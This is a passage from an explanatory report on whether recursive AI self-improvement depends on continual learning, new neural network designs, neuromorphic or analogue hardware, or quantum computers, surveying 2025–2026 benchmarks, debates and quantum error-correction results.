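The simplest way around forgetting is to leave the weights alone and keep past experience in the model's input. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested how well this works in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the tables change, so the agent also has to discard some of what it learned.

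Each system did the tasks once with its history and once with a fresh start for every question. The measure of learning was

gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 without its history and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a gain of 25 percent. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, had a gain of 25.4 percent. The same model had a gain of 18.2 percent when it kept notes instead, and a more elaborate memory system called ACE reached only 8.6 percent, although it cost the most to run. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

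However, a history cannot grow forever. In a standard Transformer, the network compares each new word fragment with all the earlier ones, so each new fragment takes more computation as the text gets longer. Notes are much shorter, and they can work well when the feedback is good. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that turns feedback on each task into short written lessons and looks them up later. It did 1.6 times as well as an agent with a fixed set of documents when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as well when it also received the correct solution after each failure.

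In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI research. Five agents worked through series of related problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, and another started afresh each time. After a quarter of the time, the copies with memory were ahead by an average of 24 points on a scale of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Memory saved time but did not reliably lead to better final answers, which suggests that agents can keep a lesson without making good use of it. Most comparisons rest on just one pair of runs each.

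Longer professional work is harder still. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, such as finding faults in a chip design, repairing them and then reporting them to customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. These figures probably understate how well the agents learn, because a task ends at the first failed assignment and all later assignments count as failed. An agent with a perfect memory could also fail because an assignment was too difficult.

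### Networks that change while they work

*Test-time training* keeps training a model on the text it is reading. In the version by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model tries to predict each next word fragment, and a program updates some of the weights after every thousand fragments. Three measures keep this stable:

- The updates change only the last quarter of the network's layers.
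- Those layers also contain fixed weights that preserve older knowledge.
- The original training prepares the weights for these updates, by rewarding the model for how well it predicts after an update.

A model with 3 billion weights predicted long texts slightly better than a standard Transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast on inputs of 128,000 fragments. But it compressed the text and lost details, so it found a short code hidden in an input of that length only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the Transformer. Test-time training counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later work.

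Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, went further with a design called Hope. They describe the standard Transformer as learning at two extreme speeds, with one part taking in every new fragment at once and the rest never changing after training. Hope adds blocks that update at speeds in between. Blocks that adapt quickly soon forget, while slower ones keep knowledge longer and can help restore what a faster block has lost. Another part of Hope produces its own training targets and sets the size of each change to its weights, so the network modifies the way it learns.

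Behrouz and colleagues ran three tests in which a model had to learn a growing number of text categories. Hope was more accurate than the methods they compared it with, including a Transformer given the examples in its input. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that Hope only postpones forgetting, because it stores new knowledge without condensing it, and that models also need a separate phase to consolidate memories. Published tests have used small models. *Proteus* (2026), for example, tested a variant of Hope with up to 1.3 billion weights. The gap between designs may change with scale, as with LSTMs and Transformers, so these results are a weak guide to how Hope would perform in the largest models.

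### Would a shortage of data slow the loop?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, expects a lack of data to slow self-improvement. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer, 2026), he argues that AI research depends on skills people learn through experience, such as running huge computer clusters and judging which experiments are worth doing. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run. Even a network that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore lack the data to learn these skills.

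Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains the job aloud. Developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this kind of data. He thinks many such delays could lengthen a rapid takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, reports a shortage of experts to design these environments. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

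Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI needs, so a more efficient method must exist. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If AI learned law, games and drug discovery equally quickly, it would probably have found a general way of learning, and a small amount of human data would be enough to check this. He also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

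The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon anyone will discover how it works. The teenager also starts with whatever evolution built into the brain. Reed's objection is weakest for programming and mathematics, where AI can produce exercises and check the answers, and strongest for research judgement. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no sign that data would soon become a bottleneck. Even if Reed is right, the delay would be a few years, and faster chips would do little to shorten it because people would have to supply the missing experience.

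The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a different kind of slowdown. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: AI can keep producing better AI, each model brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process does not lose efficiency. He accepts that AI will become central to AI research but thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions and make progress closer to linear than exponential. As developers add agents and compute, he expects more of the work to be repetition and waste.

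Lambert's first example of friction is that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. In the later stages of training, according to Lambert, more than 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging other abilities. Seven months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence against linear progress. But that finding was for well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expected AI to do well.

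Others think present methods may be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but the benchmarks of autumn 2026 show that agents still learn unreliably from experience. In a February 2026 interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that models' lack of human-style learning was puzzling but probably did not matter. He thinks learning within a long input can serve some of the functions of both short-term and long-term learning in people.

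The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that by November 2026, Patel thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. Patel is a commentator, so his change of mind is weak evidence, but it shows that someone can take the lack of continual learning seriously and still expect automated research soon.

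### Can analogue networks do more than ordinary computers?

Some people argue that the underlying problem is digital computing itself. In *The Expectations And Possibility Of Adaptive AI Hardware*, De Joya and Lars Wood, who works on analogue circuits, write that neither digital nor quantum computers can produce truly adaptive AI. They base this on work that the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag began publishing in the early 1990s.

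Siegelmann and Sontag studied recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs. They proved that if the weights are ordinary fractions, such a network can compute exactly what a general-purpose computer can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including ones whose endless digits follow no rule, the network can also solve problems that no computer program can.

The extra power comes from information stored in the digits. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But if all programs are numbered, a weight between 0 and 1 could hold every answer. Its first decimal digit would be 1 if the first program stops and 0 if it does not, its second digit would do the same for the second program, and so on. A network can read the digits in turn by multiplying the weight by ten, removing the whole-number part and repeating.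 This gives it the answer for any program, but only because the weight already contained that answer, and nobody could set such a weight without first solving the problem.

Noise removes the advantage even if someone could supply the weight. If random disturbances in a circuit amount to one part in a thousand, only about the first three digits are reliable, and each multiplication by ten makes the error ten times larger. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about 18 digits, far short of a hundred. In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that realistic noise reduces these networks to the power of a machine with a fixed amount of memory. In 1999, Maass and Sontag showed that common types of noise make them even weaker.

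A digital computer prevents errors from building up by restoring every signal to a clear 0 or 1. It can also imitate any analogue network to whatever precision the noise allows. The proof isn't about adaptive behaviour, and digital networks already adapt during training.

De Joya and Wood also say the theory is confirmed by an experiment in which an amoeba found good routes between cities in time proportional to the number of cities. However, the amoeba handled at most eight cities, which allow only 2,520 different round trips, and ordinary computers quickly find near-best routes through many thousands of cities. The result does not show that the amoeba can solve a problem that a digital computer cannot.

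### Chips that imitate nerve cells

*Neuromorphic* chips are inspired by the brain and designed to use less energy. On a GPU, much of the energy goes into moving weights between the memory and the processor. Neuromorphic chips keep the weights next to the circuits that use them. Many also send brief pulses, called spikes, as neurons do. A unit with nothing to send uses very little energy, so these chips save the most energy when only a few units are active at a time.

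IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Its successor, NorthPole, keeps memory close to the processor but does not use spikes. In 2023, IBM reported that NorthPole recognised 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU manufactured with similar technology. A year later, 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights and produced each word fragment in less than a millisecond. They were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding GPU in the comparison.

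Intel's Hala Point system, introduced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about five times the peak efficiency of an H100. But the test network had most of its connections removed, which suits a chip that saves energy by skipping inactive parts. An earlier Intel survey of results from the first Loihi chip found large savings for networks designed around spikes and feedback, but little or no benefit for conventional ones.

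Several things have kept these chips from replacing GPUs for large models:

- **Memory.** A NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at half a byte each, would fill more than 2,000 of them.
- **Sharing.** A GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for many customers' requests, which spreads the energy cost of moving it. The advantage of neuromorphic chips is therefore largest when each request needs an immediate answer.
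- **Training.** A spike either happens or does not, so a small change to a weight often has no effect on the output, and the usual training method cannot tell which way to adjust it. Researchers have found approximations, but most large networks don't use spikes. NorthPole only runs finished models.

Some neuromorphic chips, including Loihi, can change a network's weights as it runs instead of leaving them frozen. A GPU can apply the same learning rules, though it may use more energy, and on either chip the rules still have to keep the network from forgetting what it learned earlier. If neuromorphic chips eventually run large models well, they will make AI research cheaper, but no known step in self-improvement requires them.

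### Precondition or product?

A self-improvement loop can work even if a model's weights don't change while it is in use, because each round can end with a new model. That model can be trained on the notes, programs and experimental results of the previous one. Mowshowitz asks what would happen to what a model had learned on the job if its makers replaced it every two months. Written notes partly avoid this problem, since in *Learning on the Job* the lessons also helped other models.

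The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports on a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who object that engineers do all the work of retraining, from collecting the data and designing the training to rebuilding the model when it fails. The researchers propose a network with a built-in controller that would decide when and how to learn. But AI companies are trying to automate this kind of work. If AI could do all of it, the whole system would learn without human help even though each model's weights stayed fixed.

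Full autonomy may require continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning abilities in five tiers, with independent research in the fourth and the choice of research problems in the fifth. Current agents follow fixed rules for memory, as in the first tier, and show early signs of the second, in which they decide what to learn. Each tier includes the ones below it, so the ranking defines an independent researcher as one that is good at continual learning. This does not show that an AI with frozen weights and good notes would fail at independent research.

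If AI needs a better way of learning, people might have to find it first. Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at coming up with new approaches. But learning from few examples is unusually easy to score. Researchers in the BabyLM project limit the training text to 100 million words and compare how much different models learn from it. AI agents could run thousands of such trials on existing chips, and they are best at experiments that can be scored. A design that won at this size might still fail in a large model, so the search would also need some expensive tests.

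The new design could probably run on existing kinds of chip, as test-time training and Hope already do. The Transformer was one of the largest advances in network design so far, and in 2017 its inventors at Google trained their best model in three and a half days on just eight GPUs. A better network may therefore be needed for full autonomy but not for starting the loop, and AI may well help to design it.

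## Is a quantum computer necessary?

A better neural network could probably run on existing chips, but a quantum computer is a different kind of machine. Self-improving AI might need one if thinking depends on something that ordinary computers cannot do at all, or if ordinary computers could do the work but would take impossibly long.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* is a physical system, such as an atom with two energy levels, whose state can combine both. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, and the square of each is the probability of measuring the corresponding value. A qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0 in 36 percent of measurements and 1 in 64 percent. Measurement destroys the combination and leaves the qubit as either 0 or 1.

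Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other. Physicists call this *interference*. One common operation turns a 0 into a combination with amplitudes 0.71 and 0.71, and a 1 into a combination with amplitudes 0.71 and −0.71. If a program applies it once to a 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the program applies it twice before measuring, there are two routes to a 1. The route through 0 contributes 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and the route through 1 contributes 0.71 × (−0.71) = −0.5. These cancel, so the result is always 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time still gives a random result.

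A group of *n* qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^*n* possible strings of zeros and ones. With 300 qubits, that is more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer can apply a calculation to all the strings together, which popular accounts often describe as trying every answer at once. But a measurement then returns only one string, at random, with its result. An ordinary computer could do as well by picking a string at random and calculating its result. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than *n* bits of information from *n* qubits.

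A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers mostly cancel before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

### What a quantum computer can compute

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing all the amplitudes and updating them at every step. For 50 qubits, this takes about 9 million gigabytes of memory, as much as roughly 110,000 H100s have, and each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. The computer can instead recalculate amplitudes whenever it needs them, which saves memory but takes even longer. Either way, it eventually gets the same answers, so a quantum computer can offer only speed.

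*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) examines the idea that quantum computers could perform *hypercomputation*, which means solving problems that no computer program can solve, such as Turing's question of which programs eventually stop. The idea rests partly on the fact that an amplitude can have endless digits, so a single qubit could seem to hold unlimited information. Analogue networks with endlessly precise weights raised the same hope, and it fails in quantum computers for similar reasons. Measuring one qubit yields one bit, and physics limits how much information a finite region of space can contain.

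Grabowska and Gunia then argue that quantum computers will not bring about superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, because this would seem to require hypercomputation. That step is weak because an AI that improves AI would have to do the work of human researchers, and nobody has shown that human researchers solve uncomputable problems. The impossibility of hypercomputation removes one reason to think that AI needs quantum computers, but does not settle whether they would make AI much faster.

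### Does the mind depend on quantum effects?

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that people can do things that computers cannot. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem about sets of rules for proving statements in arithmetic. If the rules are consistent and powerful enough, there is always a true statement they cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can still see that the statement is true. He concluded that mathematical understanding cannot come from any set of rules a computer could run.

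Critics usually reply that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent. A mathematician could hardly know that rules complicated enough to describe a human brain are consistent. If they contain a contradiction, the mathematician is wrong about the statement, and people do make mistakes. A computer can also prove the more careful claim that the statement is true if the rules are consistent.

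Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed a physical basis for this ability. In their theory, Orchestrated Objective Reduction, quantum states form in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons. They propose that a gravitational effect physicists have yet to explain makes these states collapse, and that the collapses produce consciousness in a way no computer can calculate.

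Even if this theory is right, it gives no reason to wait for the quantum computers that companies are building. Those machines follow the known laws of quantum physics, which ordinary computers can simulate, so they would lack the uncomputable ingredient just as GPUs do. A more modest theory, in which the brain gets its speed from the sort of quantum calculation these machines are meant to perform, would support the popular claim.

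Both theories face the problem of *decoherence*, the loss of interference when a quantum system interacts with its surroundings. In the brain, water molecules and charged atoms constantly disturb quantum states. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a quantum state in a microtubule would last about 10^−13 seconds, and a combination of a neuron firing and not firing about 10^−20 seconds. Neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second to process a signal, at least ten billion times longer than the microtubule state would last.

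In 2002, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had modelled a different quantum state from the one in the theory. With their corrections, the state lasted 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, still 10 to 100 times too short for the fastest neural processes. They suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might protect it for longer, but they had no direct evidence of this in living neurons.

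More recent experiments have not settled the question. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that persists at room temperature. In the same year, researchers at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, though not necessarily a quantum one, since they also carry materials around the cell. But researchers at an underground laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce and did not find it. Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues concluded in 2022 that this made the simplest version of the Penrose and Hameroff theory highly implausible, though more complicated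 versions have not been ruled out.

None of these experiments showed a neuron using quantum states to calculate. Grabowska and Gunia also point out that people are bad at tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring large numbers. If the brain were a quantum computer, one might expect people to be good at them.

### Shor's method and Grover's method

The remaining argument that self-improving AI needs a quantum computer is speed. Dronic, for instance, expected "dramatic speedups" in optimisation and search. The gain depends heavily on the problem, as two famous algorithms show.

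Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a large number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, a pattern that repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2^2, or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern can be far too long for any computer to write out. A quantum computer calculates all the remainders in one combined state, then uses interference to cancel the results that do not fit the length of the pattern.

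People usually call this an exponential gain, although the work required by the best known method for ordinary computers grows slightly less than exponentially. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers need so long. But much of the world's digital commerce relies on factoring being difficult, and *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that decades of research with huge financial incentives have produced no efficient method for ordinary computers.

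Lov Grover's algorithm of 1996 works on almost any search but gains much less. Suppose that one of four candidates is correct and a program can test each of them. At the start, each candidate has an amplitude of 0.5. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Run the test on all the candidates together, and reverse the sign of the correct one's amplitude. It becomes −0.5, and the average amplitude falls to 0.25.
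2. Move every amplitude to the same distance on the other side of the average. The wrong candidates go from 0.5 to 0, and the correct one goes from −0.5 to 1.

One round is enough for four candidates. When there are many candidates, each round raises the correct candidate's amplitude only a little, and the algorithm needs about 0.8 × √*N* rounds for *N* candidates. A million candidates require about 800 rounds, while an ordinary computer might have to run a million tests.

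This is a quadratic gain, and researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if the test is the only source of information about the candidates. Shor's method gains much more because the problem it solves contains a hidden pattern. Nobody has found a similar pattern in the problem of designing a better AI.

### A search for a better program

Imagine an AI that improves itself by blind search. It has 10^18 candidate programs, and each test takes 10^6 steps. Testing them all takes 10^24 steps. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 steps a second would finish in

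10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days.

Grover's method needs about 8 × 10^8 tests, roughly a billionth as many. But if each step on error-corrected qubits takes 10 microseconds, one test takes 10 seconds and the search takes 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years.

Adding quantum computers would speed up the search only by the square root of their number. If a thousand of them each searched a thousandth of the candidates, the time would fall by a factor of √1,000, to about eight years. Matching the ordinary chips would take about 60 million quantum computers. A single quantum computer would be faster than the ordinary chips only on searches so large that both methods would take more than about two million years.

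The figure of 10 microseconds comes from *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023). The paper compares a single chip like Nvidia's A100 with a hypothetical quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades, with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that can all work at once. The chip could do 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the quantum computer could do 10,500. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers would take the quantum computer 200 steps in a row, so the 250 years in the example above would be much too optimistic if each step in that example were a multiplication.

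Hoefler and his co-authors then asked how simple each test would have to be for a quantum computer to overtake an ordinary one within two weeks. With a quadratic gain, even one 16-bit operation per test was too many. With a cubic gain, where an ordinary computer needs *N*^3 tests for the quantum computer's *N*, each test could contain up to 45,800 operations. With a quartic gain, where it needs *N*^4, each could contain up to 2.8 million. Most of their assumptions favoured the quantum computer, so they expect the conclusion to hold even if quantum hardware becomes many times better.

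Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, reached a similar conclusion at Google, which builds quantum computers. They calculated the shortest run in which a quantum computer could catch up:

break-even time = *q* × (*S* × *q*/*c*)^(1/(*d* − 1)).

Here *q* is the time for one test on the quantum computer, *c* is the time on one ordinary processor core, and *S* is the speedup from using many cores. The number *d* is 2 for a quadratic gain, 3 for a cubic one and 4 for a quartic one.

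The main example was simulated annealing, a method that looks for a good solution by trying random changes. One update took 0.44 seconds on the quantum computer and 7 billionths of a second on the ordinary core. The table shows the break-even times.

| Quantum gain | One core | 1,000-fold speedup from more cores | Millionfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
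| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 5 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a gain that researchers think possible for this method. The other rows show how much a better quantum algorithm would change. Faster hardware would also help. Making the slowest type of quantum operation 100 times faster would cut the 880 years to 32 days, and making it 1,000 times faster would cut them to less than 8 hours. Babbush and colleagues therefore do not rule out quadratic gains forever, but they think a thousandfold improvement would probably take a major breakthrough. They expect their conclusion to hold for energy as well as time, which weakens Wands's argument that quantum computers would let AI do more with less electricity.

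AI research can use the results of earlier tests to choose what to try next, so it needs fewer tests than a blind search through 10^18 programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, found much better agents in 80 rounds because it learned from its failures. The fewer tests a search needs, the less a quantum computer can speed it up. The tests also take much more than a million steps. A small training run of 10^19 FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours at 40 percent of full speed. About half of those operations are multiplications, which would take the quantum computer in Hoefler et al. about 15 million years at 10,500 a second.

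### Can quantum computers speed up learning?

A quantum computer would therefore need a way to learn other than repeating a GPU's arithmetic. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm that seemed to offer one. It solves huge sets of linear equations, which appear throughout statistics and machine learning, and under the right conditions its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Researchers went on to propose hundreds of algorithms for machine learning and related fields.

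The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out the conditions in *Read the Fine Print* (2015):

- The computer needs a fast way to load the data into amplitudes.
- The equations must have a simple structure, for example with most of their coefficients equal to zero.
- Small changes in the data must not change the solution much.
- The user must be satisfied with a summary of the solution. The full solution is spread over the amplitudes, and reading all of it takes at least as many runs as there are unknowns, which cancels the gain.

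Loading is hard because the data start out in ordinary memory. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could take in a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate for an ordinary chip. At that speed, the 15 trillion word fragments that Meta used for Llama 3 would take about three days to load, compared with less than half a minute for an ordinary chip. The quantum computer would have to load the data again for every run, because each measurement destroys the loaded state. A special quantum memory could provide the data faster, but Huang and colleagues explain that the best known designs need resources that grow in proportion to the data, which can remove the advantage.

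Many of the promised gains also turned out to come from assuming that data is easy to load, not from quantum physics. In 2018, Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found an ordinary algorithm for recommending products that came close to matching a quantum algorithm with a supposedly exponential advantage. A simpler task shows how this is possible. Take two very long lists of numbers, *x* and *y*, each scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The usual measure of their similarity is the sum *x*_1*y*_1 + *x*_2*y*_2 + .... A quantum computer with the lists already in its amplitudes can estimate this sum quickly. An ordinary computer can also estimate it by picking positions at random, each with a probability equal to the square of its entry in *x*, and averaging the ratio of the entry in *y* to the entry in *x*. About 10,000 picks give the answer to within roughly 0.01, whether the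 lists have a thousand entries or a trillion.

The comparison is fair only if the ordinary computer has its data in a form that allows such picks, just as the quantum computer has its data in amplitudes. Tang's approach does not remove the advantage of every quantum algorithm. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2009 algorithm still has a real advantage on some problems, but many of its proposed uses offer only modest gains.

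Researchers have also tried to build quantum versions of neural networks, which replace the weights with adjustable settings of quantum operations. Training adjusts these settings to reduce the error, much as in ordinary networks. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits, adjusting a setting in either direction hardly changes the error. They called these flat regions *barren plateaus*. The typical slope shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. With 50 qubits, it could be about 3 × 10^−8. Because each measurement gives a random result, detecting a slope that small would take about 10^15 runs.

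Some circuits avoid the plateaus because their structure is simpler. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the same structure often lets an ordinary computer simulate the circuit, sometimes after a quantum computer has collected initial data. Their evidence is a survey of known designs, so someone could still find a circuit that is both trainable and hard to simulate.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is limited partly by how often the program interacts with its environment. Grabowska and Gunia report a quadratic speedup in choosing a program's next action, but a coding agent would still have to wait for ordinary programs to run, and a quantum computer would not make them faster.

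### Where quantum learning has a proven advantage

Quantum computers have advantages in some learning problems. In 2021, Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme constructed a classification task that a quantum computer can learn efficiently. An ordinary computer cannot, unless it can efficiently solve a problem closely related to factoring. The task is artificial, and nobody needs to solve it in practice.

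Quantum computers are more promising for learning from quantum experiments. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 of the qubits in a Google processor to show that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments. It stores quantum states from several experiments and measures them together, which lets it use information that would be lost if each state were measured separately. This could be valuable in physics and chemistry. AI research, however, mostly produces text, programs and test scores, which are ordinary data rather than quantum states.

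*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a quantum computer to process ordinary data without storing it. The computer receives one random example at a time, uses it to make a small adjustment to its qubits and discards it. These adjustments gradually build up the operation that a quantum algorithm needs, and a second technique extracts a compact model that runs on an ordinary computer. Zhao and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, including sorting items into two classes, any ordinary computer working from the same stream of examples needs exponentially more memory than the quantum computer. The proof does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

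The method was tested on movie reviews and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. With fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, it needed between 10,000 and a million times less memory than the ordinary methods it was compared with. These figures come from calculations on ordinary computers, since no quantum computer has run the method on such data.

The quantum method saves memory, but self-improving AI is not obviously short of that kind of memory. An ordinary computer never needs much more than enough to store the whole data set. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with that much memory may well be faster in practice than a quantum one, because its operations are quicker. The quantum method also needs many examples. Their number grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm has to consult the data, as one of the researchers explains in Quantum Frontiers'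 *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*. The tasks are much simpler than training a language model. The classifier, for instance, draws a single flat boundary between two groups.

### The machines of late 2026

All these algorithms assume nearly perfect qubits, but real ones are unreliable. Helios, a computer made by Quantinuum, uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) gives a typical error rate of 8 in 10,000 for its operations on two qubits. At that rate, a program would fail on average after little more than a thousand such operations.

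Quantum error correction spreads the information in one *logical qubit* over many physical ones. The computer looks for errors by measuring whether small groups of these physical qubits agree with one another in certain ways. This does not reveal the stored information, which measuring each qubit directly would destroy. A program called a decoder then uses the pattern of disagreements to work out which errors probably happened.

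More physical qubits allow the code to correct more errors, but they also create more errors to correct. Above a certain physical error rate, the threshold, enlarging the code makes things worse. Below it, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*t*)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p* is the physical error rate, *t* is the threshold and *d* is the *distance* of the code, a measure of its strength. Codes with distances of 3, 5 and 7 can correct any one, two or three errors at a time. If *p* is a twelfth of *t*, each of these steps in distance makes logical errors 12 times rarer.

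Lavasani, Reed and colleagues measured roughly this on Helios in October 2026 (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*).

| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Errors per million rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 trials, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to 9. It is still far lower than the 772 errors per million rounds that Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives for Google's Willow chip. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a different code that needs fewer qubits, storing two logical qubits in a block of 20 physical ones on Helios. The experiment reached about 9 errors per million rounds after discarding 0.4 percent of the trials.

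These are tests of storage, and calculation is harder. Lavasani and colleagues found about 70 errors per million operations between two logical qubits at distance 5, and those operations were of a relatively easy type that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. To outdo an ordinary computer, a program also needs harder operations, which usually involve preparing special *magic states*. This preparation accounts for most of the delay in Babbush and colleagues' estimates. *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced that Google had demonstrated a method that uses fewer resources, called magic state cultivation, on its own hardware. If it eventually lets hard operations use about as few resources as easy ones, that would be roughly the hundredfold improvement in the annealing example, with a break-even time of 32 days.

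The largest calculations on logical qubits are still demonstrations. IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to produce random patterns that are difficult to imitate, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 hard ones. This took about 15 minutes and would take infeasibly long with the leading methods for ordinary computers. However, the task has no direct use in AI.

The physicist Thomas Wong said that known useful applications need around 100 logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits, 300 times as many as Helios has, could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. Other designs may need more. In 2025, Harvard physicists used 448 atoms to demonstrate the main elements of an error-corrected computer. One of them, Dolev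 Bluvstein, told the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) that many technical challenges remained before computers with millions of qubits could be built.

Quantinuum (2026) expects to have Apollo, a general-purpose computer with full error correction, by 2029. IBM said in 2025 that it planned a machine for 2029 that could run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, and one for 2033 that could run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits. The companies may miss or beat these dates. Even if IBM meets its 2033 target, the search for a better program would take at least 800,000 times as many operations as that machine could perform reliably.

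The most accurate machines are also slow. On Helios, a round of error correction takes a few milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the 10 microseconds in the search example. Google's superconducting qubits are much faster but make more errors. A useful quantum computer for search would need the accuracy of Helios and at least the speed of Google's qubits.

### Which technology is helping the other?

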